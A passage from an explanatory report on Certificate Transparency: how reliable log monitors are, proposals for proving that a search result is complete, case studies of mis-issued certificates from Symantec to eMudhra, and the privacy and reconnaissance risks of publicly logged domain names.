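A website owner needs very few of these entries. Li and colleagues found that websites ranked between 500,000th and one millionth in popularity had an average of about eight valid certificates each. To find them without help, the owner would have to download as much data as a company that monitors the whole web. A company that has already read the logs can add another customer at almost no cost, so a few companies read them for everybody. Users of a small log can read it themselves. For example, the program that looks up keys in Valsorda's directory has an option to read the entire log and pick out the entries for one email address.

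According to Transparency.dev, the CA Comodo (now Sectigo) launched its free search website, crt.sh, in September 2015, and Facebook launched its free monitor in December 2016. SSLMate's Cert Spotter offers searches and alerts. Sun and colleagues also list Censys, which offers searches, and several services that only send alerts, including Cloudflare's and DigiCert's. Newer search services include ctlogs.dev and MerkleMap.

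All of these monitors need large databases. Ayer found the 16 CAs' faulty certificates in a 51-terabyte database that holds the contents of every log. He says its main purpose is to run Cert Spotter and SSLMate's search service. MerkleMap keeps more than 18 billion certificates in a single database. Monitors also have to keep up with new logs and handle certificates that don't follow the standard format.

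Customers pay for part of this monitoring. Sun and colleagues calculated that, beyond a free allowance, a search cost at least $0.04 at Censys and $0.002 at SSLMate. The owners of crt.sh and Facebook's monitor charged nothing and covered the cost themselves. Much of what the paid services sell has little to do with false certificates. Cert Spotter also tracks when certificates expire, and ctlogs.dev sells lists of all of a domain's hostnames that have had certificates. Security testers use these lists to find a company's servers, and investors can use them to examine a firm before buying it.

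The ctlogs.dev site also promises that a false certificate for a customer's domain will be visible there "long before it is used against you". No monitor can guarantee that, because an attacker can use a certificate as soon as the CA issues it.

### Certificates that the searches missed

Li and colleagues first obtained 102 certificates from Let's Encrypt for names under two domains of their own, so they knew what a complete search should return. They then searched for the certificates in five services. Cert Spotter, crt.sh, Censys and a search page run by Google returned all 102, each within eight hours of logging. Facebook's monitor still lacked 21 of them about four weeks later.

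They had no such list for other people's websites, so they searched the same five services for 6,000 domains, combined the results, and counted a certificate as missing from a service if another had returned it. For the 1,000 most popular websites, Censys missed 12.6% of the certificates, crt.sh 14.4%, Facebook 34.0%, SSLMate 47.1% and Google 52.3%. For less popular websites, the figures ranged from 0.1% to 22.2%. The true gaps may have been larger, since all five services could have missed the same certificate.

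SSLMate's founder, Ayer, disputed the findings in a reply to Kimura (2023) in the Chrome policy mailing list thread *Reliability of Monitors*. He wrote that the researchers had read only the first page of multi-page results and had counted draft certificates as missing when Cert Spotter had returned the final versions. He added that they had corrected some of these errors before publication but had never been able to show him any properly logged certificate that Cert Spotter lacked.

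Ayer was defending his own product, but the study's details partly support him. SSLMate refused searches for four very large domains, including amazonaws.com, and its search for zendesk.com timed out. Ayer said customers could pay for access to such domains. Together, amazonaws.com and zendesk.com had 77,647 certificates, which could explain about two-fifths of SSLMate's shortfall. His objections don't explain the gaps at the other four services.

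Another participant, Matt Palmer, advised customers to rely on a contract in which the monitor guarantees complete results. A bank might receive compensation under such a contract after an attack, but the contract wouldn't reveal the missing certificate in time to prevent the attack.

Sun and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, tested six services every day from 25 January to 16 March 2020. They searched for 3,996 domains and collected 964,050 different certificates. The delay in the table is the time a service took to return nearly all the new certificates it eventually found.

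| Service | Missed on at least one day | Never returned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| crt.sh | 8.4% | 0 | 6 days |
| Google | 9.9% | 19,939 | 2 days |
| Censys | 21.4% | 3,007 | 15 days |
| Cert Spotter | 32.2% | 0 | 2 days |
| Entrust | 64.5% | 517,837 | 34 days |
| Facebook | 65.7% | 384,560 | 3–4 days |

Cert Spotter performed better than the second column suggests. Nearly four-fifths of its missing certificates came from searches for ondemand.com on one day and cisco.com on another. Both returned an error message, so a customer would have known to try again. The researchers found no bugs in Cert Spotter, which fits Ayer's account better than it fits the 47.1% in the earlier study.

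Silent omissions are more dangerous. Facebook's search lost certificates when the results filled more than one page, a fault that affected 592,902 certificates in the trial. Facebook fixed it in September 2020 but then limited each search to 10,000 results, starting with the oldest, so a search for microsoft.com returned only expired certificates. Entrust's search was case-sensitive, although browsers ignore case in domain names, so an attacker could have hidden a certificate for www.facebook.com by writing the name as "WwW.fAceBOoK.cOm".

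Delays matter too. DigiNotar's attackers obtained the Google certificate 25 days before using it on a large scale, so a 15-day delay would still have left time to act, but a 34-day delay might not have. Another attacker might not wait at all. Sun and colleagues recommended a maximum delay of less than four days, because some certificates may be valid for only four days. With a longer delay, a search that leaves out expired certificates might never show these.

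When the researchers reported their findings to Google, the company replied that its search page was not a monitor as defined in RFC 6962 and was unsuitable for deep security analysis. Google has since suspended the page. *Analyzing Compliance and Complications of Integrating Internationalized X.509 Certificates* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that Entrust stopped offering searches for publicly trusted certificates in January 2025. The 2020 figures are therefore a poor guide to the services available now.

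Zhang and colleagues tested whether someone in control of a CA could hide a certificate by putting unusual characters in it. crt.sh, Facebook and MerkleMap returned such certificates, but Cert Spotter missed some. Cert Spotter read only the text before a slash in the "common name", an older field for the domain, and could ignore the field altogether if it contained a space. This is unlikely to endanger Chrome or Safari users, because those browsers ignore the common name and look for the domain in another field. The researchers found no evidence of real attacks.

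Because MerkleMap refuses to read static logs, its customers would not see a certificate that an attacker logged only there, unless somebody copied it to an older log.

All three studies tested searches, although an owner is more likely to learn of a false certificate from an alert. None of them measured how many owners subscribe to alerts or how they respond to them. Sun and colleagues say only that ordinary owners more often use an outside service than run their own monitor. If nobody watches a domain, a false certificate for it can go unnoticed until it expires, even if every monitor has a copy.

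### Proving that nothing is missing

An inclusion proof shows that a certificate is in a log, but not that a list of search results is complete. A log stores entries in order of arrival, so a false certificate for a bank could be at any position. A search service could return ten certificates for the bank, each with a valid inclusion proof, and leave out an eleventh. Transparency.dev points out that this is true even if the log's operator runs the search. Anyone who wants to be certain that nothing is missing has to download every entry.

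One remedy is to check the services against each other. Sun and colleagues wrote a program, called a watcher, that sends the same search to several services and reports any differences. It downloaded 1.19 megabytes per domain on average and took under three minutes, so a domain owner could easily run it. But it can't detect a certificate that every service has missed.

Dahlberg and Pulls (2017), in *Verifiable Light-Weight Monitoring for Certificate Transparency Logs*, proposed a way to prove completeness. For each checkpoint, a log would build a second, smaller Merkle tree of the certificates added since the previous checkpoint. It would sort this tree by domain name, with the parts of each name reversed so that subdomains come right after their parent domain, and include the tree's top hash in the signed checkpoint.

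Suppose a batch contains eight names:

```
1  com.atlas
2  com.bakery
3  com.bank
4  com.bank.login
5  com.bookshop
6  net.garden
7  org.choir
8  org.museum
```

The owner of bank.com should hear about entries 3 and 4. The service sends those two, their neighbours 2 and 5, and the hashes h1, h6 and h78. The owner hashes the four entries and works up the tree as in an inclusion proof. If the result matches the signed top hash, the four entries are next to each other in the tree. Because the list is sorted, every certificate for bank.com must be between com.bakery and com.bookshop, so there can't be a third one in this batch. If there were no certificates for bank.com, the two neighbours would be next to each other, which would prove there were none.

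The owner doesn't need to trust the service, but at least one honest monitor has to download the whole batch and check that the log sorted it correctly and left nothing out. Owners also need protection against split views. Each checkpoint carries a running number, so an owner can tell if the service has skipped one.

Dahlberg and Pulls used data from Google's Icarus log, which published a checkpoint about once an hour. They estimated that an owner would download about one kilobyte of proofs per checkpoint instead of a typical batch of 32.6 megabytes. That comes to 24 kilobytes a day for each log, plus any matching certificates. They also estimated that one processor core could produce proofs for 288 million owners an hour. Sunlight logs publish a checkpoint about once a second, so they would need to build the sorted trees less often than that to keep the number of proofs manageable.

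The scheme depends on an extra field in checkpoints that only version 2 of the Certificate Transparency specification provides. Treitz knows of no software that has adopted version 2, and Ayer calls it "dead-on-arrival", partly because it was incompatible with the existing system.

A verifiable map is another way to prove that something is absent. Transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains that a map uses the hash of a key, such as a domain name, to give the key a fixed place in a Merkle tree. The tree has 2²⁵⁶ places, but nearly all are empty, so a computer can calculate the top hash without storing them all. A service can prove that it has nothing for a name by showing that the name's place is empty. Google also described a map derived from a log's entries, so that others can rebuild the map and check it.

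Transparency.dev's *Verifiable Index* applies the idea to searches. Like the index of a book, it lists the positions in the log where each search term occurs. Its own checkpoint fixes the index's contents for a log of a given size. The owner looks up a name, checks the proof, and fetches only the entries at the listed positions. The index can be separate from the log, so the log's format doesn't have to change.

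Transparency.dev describes the index as an experiment and a part-time "20% project" that isn't on its near-term roadmap. The Rust package siglog contains another implementation. As with the sorted trees, someone honest must still read the entire log and rebuild the index to check it, but the checker doesn't have to be the service that the owner uses for searches.

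## How wrongly issued certificates were caught

Often only a domain's owner can recognise a false certificate, but anyone who examines a log entry can find some faults, such as an easily guessed key or a signature method that the rules forbid. The main cases since 2015 include both kinds of fault, and misconduct that left no trace in any certificate.

### Symantec's test certificates

On 14 September 2015, Symantec signed a precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. Chrome had required CAs to log extended-validation certificates since January, and this was one, so Symantec had submitted it to logs run by Google and DigiCert. Google found it in the logs and announced the discovery on 18 September. Symantec said that employees had created it during an internal test, and it dismissed them. The certificate was valid for one day, and Google had no reason to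 think that users had been at risk.

Symantec then reported that it had issued 23 test certificates for domains belonging to five organisations without their knowledge. Ryan Sleevi of the Chrome team wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) that Google found several more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec searched again and found another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered. Google then required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016.

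This requirement helped to expose the next batch. In January 2017 Ayer found logged certificates for example.com that Symantec had issued the previous July. ICANN, which holds the domain, confirmed to him that it had not authorised them. He also listed many certificates with "test" in their names. According to press reports, the batch totalled 108 certificates, of which nine lacked the domain owner's permission and 99 contained company details that nobody had properly checked.

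CrossCert, a Korean partner firm, had issued the certificates through Symantec's systems. Google and Mozilla questioned Symantec about its partners, and in March 2017 Google concluded that the problem extended to at least 30,000 certificates issued over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated but accepted that 127 were wrongly issued. The logs couldn't settle the argument, because a certificate doesn't show whether CrossCert carried out the required checks. Chrome stopped accepting Symantec's older certificates in April 2018 and the rest in October. By then Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert.

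### WoSign's false dates and hidden purchase

In June 2015 an administrator at the University of Central Florida discovered that WoSign, a Chinese CA, would issue a certificate for a whole domain to someone who controlled only a subdomain. GitHub gives its users subdomains, and he used his to get a certificate for github.com. He told WoSign, which revoked that certificate but not a similar one for his university. GitHub's security team informed Google in August 2016, and Google and Mozilla began a public investigation.

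CAs had to stop using SHA-1, an ageing hash function, on 1 January 2016 because researchers expected that attackers would soon be able to make two certificates with the same SHA-1 hash and move a CA's signature from one to the other. The most serious finding was that WoSign kept issuing SHA-1 certificates after that date and dated them December 2015.

A certificate contains whatever date its CA writes in it, so the investigators had to look for other evidence. Many of the suspicious certificates were dated the same Sunday in December, though WoSign normally issued very few on Sundays. A certificate for the Australian payments company Tyro had that date too, but Tyro didn't start using it until June 2016. StartCom, an Israeli CA that was supposed to be independent of WoSign, had issued the certificate. Company registers showed that WoSign had bought StartCom in 2015. WoSign had not disclosed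 the purchase, although Mozilla required CAs to disclose changes of ownership.

According to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016), both companies denied backdating certificates and denied WoSign's purchase of StartCom until Mozilla had enough evidence to prove both. Mozilla stopped trusting certificates that either company dated after 21 October 2016. It also stopped accepting audits from Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, WoSign's auditor. The logs helped the investigators compare dates but did not record who owned StartCom.

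### Entries that nobody read

On 18 April 2023 Let's Encrypt issued a certificate for jabber.ru, a Russian messaging service, to somebody who did not run it. The recipient had gained control of the traffic to the service's servers at Hetzner and Linode, two hosting companies, and could therefore pass Let's Encrypt's check. Let's Encrypt had broken no rule. More certificates followed, and the recipient used them to read connections to the service for at least 90 days and possibly six months.

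The certificates were in the public logs all this time, but the operators had no alerts set up. They noticed the attack on 16 October, when the interceptor let a certificate expire and an administrator saw a warning. They then searched the logs and worked out when the interception might have begun. Their account, *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode* (2023), says they suspect the authorities ordered the hosting companies to cooperate. It recommends subscribing to a log monitor, which would probably have alerted them in April.

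Even a company as large as Cloudflare missed twelve such entries. They were for certificates that Fina, a Croatian CA, issued between February 2024 and August 2025 for 1.1.1.1, the internet address of Cloudflare's public DNS service. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. It had broken the basic rule that a CA must check that the applicant controls a name or address before issuing a certificate for it.

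Cloudflare runs a certificate log and sells certificate alerts, but it learned about the unauthorized certificates for 1.1.1.1 from outsiders in September 2025. It listed three failures of its own in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025). Its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses. It had too many legitimate certificates for staff to review every alert by hand, and no adequate filter. It had also left alerts off for some of its domains because of the noise.

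The danger was limited because Microsoft's was the only large trust store that included Fina. Fina revoked the certificates, and Cloudflare found no evidence that they had been abused. An outsider could suspect the certificates because 1.1.1.1 is a well-known address and Fina was an unlikely supplier, but Cloudflare had to confirm that it hadn't ordered them.

### Three hijacked country domains

In late September 2026 attackers compromised the country domains .gh (Ghana), .sl (Sierra Leone) and .as (American Samoa). This let them change the DNS records of domains under them without breaking into the companies that owned those domains. They could then pass the CAs' checks and obtain certificates. Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026) finds no reason to think that the CAs did anything wrong.

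Domain Brief's *Angreifer kapern .gh, .sl und .as und erhalten Zertifikate für Google-Domains* used the logs to date the certificates. Let's Encrypt issued certificates for google.com.gh and youtube.com.gh on 22 September, for three Google and YouTube names under .sl on 25 September, and for google.as and youtube.as on 27 September. The first two lasted until 26 September and the others until 1 October, so each lasted four to six days. Sectigo's certificate service, ZeroSSL, issued another for google.com.sl. Fadda (2026), in *Certificati veri per domini falsi*, counts twelve certificates for Google and YouTube in all.

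It isn't clear who first noticed the hijacks. Google wrote on 6 October that it had learned of them the previous week, apparently after the first revocations, but did not explain how. It blocked the certificates for its own domains in Chrome, then searched the logs and found more for other organisations. Fadda reports that Google could not guarantee it had identified every victim. A log search can find certificates issued for .gh names during the attack, but some of those may have been ordered by the domains' real owners.

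The news site iTnews counted 32 unauthorised certificates, issued between 22 and 27 September. According to CircleID's *DNS Hijacks Across Three ccTLDs Linked to 32 Unauthorized HTTPS Certificates*, iTnews compared the logs with Chrome's list of blocked certificates, and nobody has independently reproduced the count. The comparison relies on Google's judgement of which certificates were unauthorised, so it would miss any that Google missed. Most of the certificates in each attack were issued within about 90 minutes, which left little time for an owner to intervene before the attacker had them all.

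Google advised owners to monitor every domain they hold and to publish CAA records, which are DNS entries naming the CAs that may issue certificates for a domain. CAA would have been weak protection here, because an attacker who controls the DNS can also change those records. Monitoring would still have worked. Big companies often register their names under dozens of country endings without using them, and an alert for an unused name is easy to judge because the owner rarely orders certificates for it.

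### eMudhra's one-byte keys

On 17 October 2026, a researcher using the name Wayne reported that he had the private keys of eight intermediate certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian CA. An intermediate certificate lets a CA issue certificates without using its most valuable key, the root key, which browsers trust. Anyone with an intermediate's private key can issue certificates for any website. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (Jackson, 2026), Wayne signed the sentence "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each key as proof.

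Helme had worked out all eight private keys on his laptop in under a second, rather than stealing them. Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, explains that these keys use an elliptic curve, a kind of arithmetic on points. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is *d* × *G*, where *G* is a fixed point that everybody knows. Working back from the public key to *d* is impractical if *d* is a random 384-bit number, but eMudhra's eight values each fitted in a single byte (one was 4). An attacker could calculate 1 × *G*, 2 × *G*, 3 × *G* and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate, which would take at most 255 steps.

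eMudhra blamed a script that had produced weak keys alongside the intended ones, according to Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities*. The certificates dated from April 2025, so anyone who thought of trying could have found the keys during the next 17 months. Sectigo had the same opportunity, since it signed a second set of certificates for these keys in May 2025. Every routine check of a certificate's structure would have passed, as Helme points out, because 4 × *G* is a perfectly valid public key.

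Mozilla's *eMudhra*, the public ticket for the incident, links to an older ticket that may have been an early clue, about invalid signatures on eMudhra's lists of revoked certificates. If eMudhra signed those lists with the intended keys, the signatures would not have matched certificates that contained the weak keys.

Six of the eight intermediates were for websites and two were for signing software. EconoTimes' *Chrome and Firefox Block eMudhra Certificates After Key Flaw* (2026) reports that before Chrome blocked the six, Google searched the logs and found no website certificates from them. This was evidence that nobody had used the keys against Chrome's users, since Chrome would have rejected an unlogged certificate. Somebody with eMudhra's keys could not have deleted entries from the logs, as DigiNotar's intruder could from that company's own records, because other companies ran them.

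The argument doesn't apply to programs that ignore SCTs, or to the two keys for signing software, because browsers' logging rules cover only website certificates. Chrome and Firefox blocked the weak intermediates on the day of the report. Apple didn't fix the command-line programs supplied with its computers, including curl and git, until 9 November, according to anoni.net's *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026).

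### Who can tell that an entry is wrong

The weak keys show that a fault may go unchecked for a long time even when anyone could check for it. But once somebody thinks of a test, they can run it by computer on every certificate in the logs, without needing permission or knowing who owns the domains. The result is also hard to dispute. eMudhra could not argue with a signature made with its own private key, whereas Symantec and Google argued for months about whether CrossCert's certificates were wrong.

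This kind of check only partly works for a backdated certificate. Anyone can see the SHA-1 signature and the stated date, but checking whether the date is true requires evidence of when others first saw the certificate. A log's timestamp helps because it comes from someone other than the CA. It can't prove backdating by itself, since anyone may submit an old certificate to a log years after its issue. But an SCT embedded in a certificate must be older than the finished certificate, so if a certificate dated December contains an SCT from the following January, the CA has written a false date.

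If a certificate's only fault is that the domain owner didn't authorize it, its log entry may contain no errors. Let's Encrypt followed its normal procedure when it issued a jabber.ru certificate to an interceptor, and that certificate had the same form as those it issued to the operators. Outsiders can still report suspicious certificates, as Ayer did for example.com, but they rely on odd names, unlikely issuers or bursts of activity, and the owner must confirm whether a certificate was authorized. An owner with few domains and a regular certificate supplier can judge an alert in seconds. Cloudflare's experience suggests that this is much harder for a company with a huge number of certificates unless it keeps a machine-readable record of the ones it ordered.

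### Distrust and public incident reports

Browser makers' main sanction against a CA is distrust, where the browser stops accepting certificates that lead back to the CA's root. Distrust can end a CA's business in website certificates, since few customers will pay for a certificate that produces an error page. It also hurts customers who have done nothing wrong, so browser makers often refuse only new certificates and keep accepting existing ones until they expire.

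Browser makers were removing CAs' roots as a sanction before most certificates were in logs. In 2015 the Chinese CA CNNIC gave an intermediate certificate to an outside company. The company put it in a device that intercepted employees' connections and produced false certificates for Google domains. Google (2015) called this "a serious breach of the CA system". It removed CNNIC's roots from its products but accepted existing certificates for a limited time, and told CNNIC to adopt Certificate Transparency before applying to return.

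Distrusting only a CA's new certificates requires a reliable way to tell them from old ones. For WoSign, Mozilla used the date in the certificate, which WoSign had previously falsified, and threatened to remove the company's roots at once if it found more backdating. Apple instead accepted certificates from one WoSign intermediate only if they were in public logs by 19 September 2016. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* applies a similar idea to eMudhra's remaining root, G1. Chrome refuses a certificate under G1 if its earliest SCT is later than 16 November 2026. To get round the deadline, eMudhra would need a log operator to sign a false timestamp.

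Browser makers usually distrust a CA only after a public inquiry. The CA must file an incident report, normally on Mozilla's bug tracker, that explains what went wrong, which certificates are affected and how the CA will fix the cause. Anyone can ask questions there, and browser makers judge the CA partly by its answers. Outsiders can also check the CA's list of bad certificates against the logs, which are an independent record, as Google did when Symantec reported only 23.

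eMudhra and the browser makers disagreed more about the company's answers to their questions than about the original fault. eMudhra said it had acted diligently and revoked the eight intermediates within 14 hours. But The Dispute Index's *eMudhra certificate compromise response dispute* (2026) reports that Mozilla sent questions on 20 October and still had no answers on 23 October. By then eMudhra had announced it would leave the global market for website certificates. It apologised for the key-generation flaw on 26 October and promised an independent review.

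The questions also uncovered a problem with eight more intermediate keys that eMudhra had created at the same ceremony in April 2025. These keys were not weak, but they had passed through the memory of an ordinary program outside the secure hardware meant to hold them. anoni.net reports that eMudhra confirmed the problem only in early November, after the browser makers had discussed the relevant rule. The company revoked those intermediates on 7 November and filed its full incident report three days later. No log could have exposed this fault, because copying a key does not change it.

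Google removed G3, the root behind the weak keys, from Chrome's trust store within weeks. It restricted G1 because eMudhra had not convincingly shown that the danger was confined to the known weak keys. Google treated unanswered questions as a reason for distrust and did not have to prove that G1 itself was compromised. This is a harsh standard, but a browser maker can't inspect a CA's hardware, and if it waited for proof of an attack, people might already have been harmed.

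This disrupted customers. A group of American customers with about 30,800 certificates under G3 had moved to G1 by late October. anoni.net believes this group was InCommon, a certificate service for American universities. InCommon then had to switch to another CA and asked its members to replace their certificates by 16 November. Firefox users also reported that two Indian government websites no longer loaded, and Mozilla closed both reports as duplicates of the eMudhra ticket.

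Symantec got far more time than eMudhra. Three years passed between Google's discovery of the test certificate and the final removal, compared with ten days between Wayne's report and the date Google set for removing eMudhra's G3 root. This is partly because a key that anybody can guess is a more urgent problem than poor supervision. But the threat of distrust is also credible mainly when customers can switch to another CA, and Symantec was one of the largest, so removing it overnight would have broken a large part of the web.

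### What the logs revealed

People reading the logs were the first to find the wrongly issued certificates in both Symantec cases and in Fina's. A customer first discovered the problem at WoSign, and the interception at jabber.ru was discovered because the interceptor was careless. Wayne found eMudhra's weak keys by testing public certificates, which doesn't require a log. In most of these cases, however, investigators later used the logs to find related certificates or estimate how long an attack had lasted. It is impossible to tell from the record how many false certificates expired unnoticed.

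| Case | First noticed by | Time from issue to discovery | Could a stranger tell from the entry? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symantec, google.com, 2015 | Google, in the logs | At most 4 days | No, Google had to recognise it | Compulsory logging |
| Symantec, example.com and others, 2017 | Ayer, in the logs | About 6 months for example.com | Could suspect it; ICANN confirmed | Distrust, completed in October 2018 |
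| WoSign and StartCom, 2016 | A customer, then public investigators | 14 months before Google heard of the github.com certificate | Partly, by comparing dates; not the purchase | Distrust of both CAs |
| jabber.ru, 2023 | An administrator who saw an expired certificate | About 6 months | No | Interception ended; no CA at fault |
| Fina, 1.1.1.1, 2025 | Outsiders, in the logs | Up to 18 months | Could suspect it; Cloudflare confirmed | Certificates revoked |
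| .gh, .sl and .as, 2026 | Unclear; Google used the logs to find other victims | Days | Could suspect it from the timing | Certificates blocked and revoked; no CA at fault |
| eMudhra, 2026 | Wayne, by testing keys | 17 months | Yes, by testing the key | Weak intermediates blocked; one root removed and another restricted |

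## What public certificate logs give away

Google could search for more victims of the country-domain hijacks because anyone can read the domain names in a logged certificate. Attackers and competitors can read them too. If a bakery gets a certificate for payroll.bakery.com, readers of the logs learn that it has a payroll server on the internet. The bakery can't withdraw the entry, even if it shuts the server down the next day.

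### What the names reveal

Scheitle, Gasser and colleagues counted the labels in front of each registered domain in every logged certificate (*The Rise of Certificate Transparency and Its Implications on the Internet Ecosystem*, 2018). The most common was www, with 61.1 million occurrences. The label cpanel, which appeared 8.2 million times, marks a website's control panel, an obvious place to try stolen passwords. Labels such as dev and test, which suggest unfinished systems, each appeared about 250,000 times.

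The researchers also used the logs to guess further names. They noted which labels were common under which endings, such as api under .cloud, and tried them on other domains with the same ending. Of 210.7 million guesses, about 18.8 million were real names, after allowing for domains that answer to any name. A large public list of host names lacked 17.7 million of these. Outsiders may therefore guess a name that a company keeps out of the logs, because other companies' entries show what such servers are usually called.

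Roberts and Levin (2019), in *When Certificate Transparency Is Too Transparent*, looked for more sensitive information by searching certificates for 10,000 common American surnames and 7,579 given names. They then examined the domains with the most matches by hand. A multi-level marketing company had put the full names of 376 sellers in its web addresses. Seven websites that gave users their own subdomains had exposed more than 130,000 usernames. IBM's database service Compose had turned customers' email addresses into host names, which exposed 5,861 addresses, nearly half of them at IBM.

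Certificate logs have also leaked business secrets. Roberts and Levin identified more than 4,000 customers of a Microsoft security service because its host names often included the customer's name. The television company Discovery got a certificate with "samsungtv" in the name eight months before it released its app for Samsung televisions. If a website gets a certificate for each new user, a competitor can track its growth by counting its log entries.

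In the leaks Roberts and Levin found, the person exposed was often not the one who ordered the certificate. Someone who signs up for a free web page chooses a username, and the hosting company then publishes it permanently in the logs, perhaps without realising. Some of the websites had closed by the time of the study, but their users' names were still in the logs. Roberts and Levin picked out the worst cases, so their results don't show how common such leaks are.

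### Visitors within seconds

To find out who follows the logs, Scheitle and colleagues got certificates in spring 2018 for 11 subdomains with random 12-character names that they mentioned nowhere else. The first DNS query for each name arrived between 73 and 197 seconds after the log entry, and the first web requests came between 59 minutes and 19 days after it. One machine, on a network known for ignoring abuse complaints, tried 30 ports, the numbered entry points for services such as email and remote login.

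Pletinckx, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiably Vulnerable*, added a control group. For 200 days in 2021, they compared websites that had logged certificates with identical ones that had self-signed, unlogged certificates. The first DNS query for a logged name came after 23 seconds and the first web request after 84 seconds.

The difference was clearest for IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, where the logged website received about 2,700 packets of data and the unlogged one received none. Tanveer, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling IPv6 Scanning Dynamics*, explain that IPv6 has far too many addresses for anyone to try them all, so scanners need clues about which ones are in use. DNS queries surged again whenever Pletinckx and colleagues renewed a certificate, but they called the extra traffic fairly mild and saw no reason for website administrators to worry about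 its volume.

In *Uninvited Guests*, Kondracki, So and Nikiforakis tried to work out what the visitors wanted. Between November 2021 and January 2022 they obtained 4,657 certificates for names that nobody could have guessed. Some names included brands that phishers often imitate, such as PayPal. Others suggested vulnerable software, and the rest contained harmless words such as the names of fruits and colours. The websites received 1.5 million requests from 31,898 internet addresses. On average, the first request came 5.9 minutes after the certificate, and the fastest came after 12 seconds.

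Most visitors went only to the names that contained brands, and nearly 80% of the visitors to those names made only one request. Kondracki and colleagues think many of these visitors were security companies looking for phishing sites. Only 272 addresses sent requests that matched known attacks, though 675 tried to log in to decoy services such as remote access. The real danger may be greater, because every page carried a notice that it was part of a study, which could have deterred attackers.

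During the experiment, news broke of a serious flaw in Log4j, which is widely used software. The researchers' servers received attempts to exploit it from 181 addresses that had scanned the internet and from only three that had used the logged names. Two of those three belonged to organisations that fight abuse. Attackers who wanted to reach as many servers as possible evidently didn't need the logs at the time.

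The logs are more useful for finding sites that run a particular application. Ravalico, Trevisan and Drago (2025), in *Poster—Reconnaissance via Certificate Transparency Logs*, searched one day's entries for words associated with 27 applications that people run on their own servers. They found more than 96,000 candidate domains and visited them to check. The median match rate, meaning the share of candidates that really ran the application, was 10.9%.

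### Taking over a website before its owner

WordPress, a popular program for running websites, has a set-up page that the owner opens in a browser after copying the program to a server. The page asks for no password, because this is where the owner chooses one. Böck (2022), in *Certificate Transparency data is used to compromise WordPress before installation*, describes how attackers took advantage of this:

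1. The owner gets a certificate for the new website, and its name appears in a log within minutes.
2. The attacker's program, which follows the logs, visits the website and finds the set-up page.
3. It completes the set-up, which makes the attacker the administrator, and uploads malicious code as a plug-in.
4. It undoes the installation but leaves behind a small hidden program that will let the attacker back in.
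5. The owner goes through the set-up as usual and notices nothing.

In 2022, owners reported on the WordPress and Let's Encrypt forums that attackers had broken into their WordPress sites. According to PortSwigger's *WordPress sites getting hacked within seconds of TLS certificates being issued*, the attackers struck before owners could start setting up the sites. They then used the sites to flood others with traffic.

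Böck had warned the developers of WordPress and several similar programs in 2017. He suggested that the set-up page ask the owner to place a file with a random code on the server, which a stranger couldn't do. Among them, only Joomla added any protection, and it was partial. WordPress was still vulnerable in May 2022.

In *Ready or Not, Here I Come*, Kondracki, Ferdman and Nikiforakis measured how often owners leave this opening. In summer 2022 they took a random 1% of the names in the logs, picked out the new websites, and visited each at least four times in a week. Of 548,238 websites, 873 had an open WordPress set-up page on the first visit, and these pages stayed open for 12 hours on average. Since this was a 1% sample, there were probably tens of thousands of such pages during the ten-week study.

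The researchers also found that 200,421 of the websites became more secure after their names were logged. Some changes were minor, such as no longer showing visitors the server software's version. But 124,307 of the websites had at first let anyone connect to a sensitive service, such as a database or remote login, and later closed it.

Pletinckx and colleagues found that new websites were no more likely than established ones to run server software with known flaws. This is compatible with the WordPress finding, since a half-finished installation can be dangerous even if its software is up to date. They were more worried about neglected websites. They searched an old log for domain names whose last certificate had expired, and found about 11 million still online with an expired certificate. These sites tended to run older software with more known flaws. An attacker can find them the same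 way, because the log keeps its old entries.

### Ways to keep a name private

The simplest precaution is to secure a server before getting its certificate. That protects the server but doesn't hide its name.

A wildcard certificate for \*.bakery.com covers payroll.bakery.com without naming it. It covers only one level, so it wouldn't work for test.payroll.bakery.com. In *Structure and Origin of CT Based Domain Lists*, Lehle, Sattler and Zirngibl (2023) found that wildcards made up 18.0% of the names in a list taken from the logs. A wildcard certificate also makes a break-in more serious, because every server that uses the certificate holds its private key. A thief who gets into the least protected server can impersonate the payroll server.

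The bakery could instead run a private CA and not log its certificates, but it would have to add that CA to the trust store of every device that connects. This is feasible for office computers but not for customers' phones. Until June 2026 it could also have bought an unlogged certificate from DigiCert, but the main browsers would have rejected it.

Redaction was meant to avoid these drawbacks by showing only bakery.com in the log entry, while the certificate itself contained the full name. Symantec ran a special log called Deneb for this purpose. Redaction led Chrome to reject some of Symantec's certificates in 2016, but engineers were still trying to standardise it in 2017. They eventually dropped the proposals because monitors can't check hidden names.

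A monitor could still have alerted the bakery to a certificate issued under its domain, and the bakery could have checked this against its own records. But on a hosting service where thousands of people have subdomains, a user couldn't have told whether a hidden entry was for her own page. Outsiders would also have been unable to see the odd-looking names that often lead them to mis-issued certificates.

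*Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (Eskandarian, Messeri and colleagues, 2017) proposed a more careful version, in which the log would store a cryptographic commitment, a value that fixes the hidden label without revealing it. The website would give browsers the information needed to open the commitment and check that the log entry was for the right name. This would stop a CA from logging one hidden name and using another. Monitors still couldn't read the label, and Roberts and Levin point out that the timing of entries would still leak information, such as how fast a website was gaining users.

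### The case for exposure

Supporters of full disclosure argue that the logs can expose false certificates only if nobody can choose to hide one. The security training organisation SANS made this argument against letting customers opt out of logging, saying that malicious customers "would certainly opt out". It preferred redaction, but phishers could exploit that too. Scheitle and colleagues found more than 126,000 suspected phishing names in the logs, including paypal.com-account-security.money. Redaction would have hidden the word "paypal" because it comes before the registered domain, com-account-security.money.

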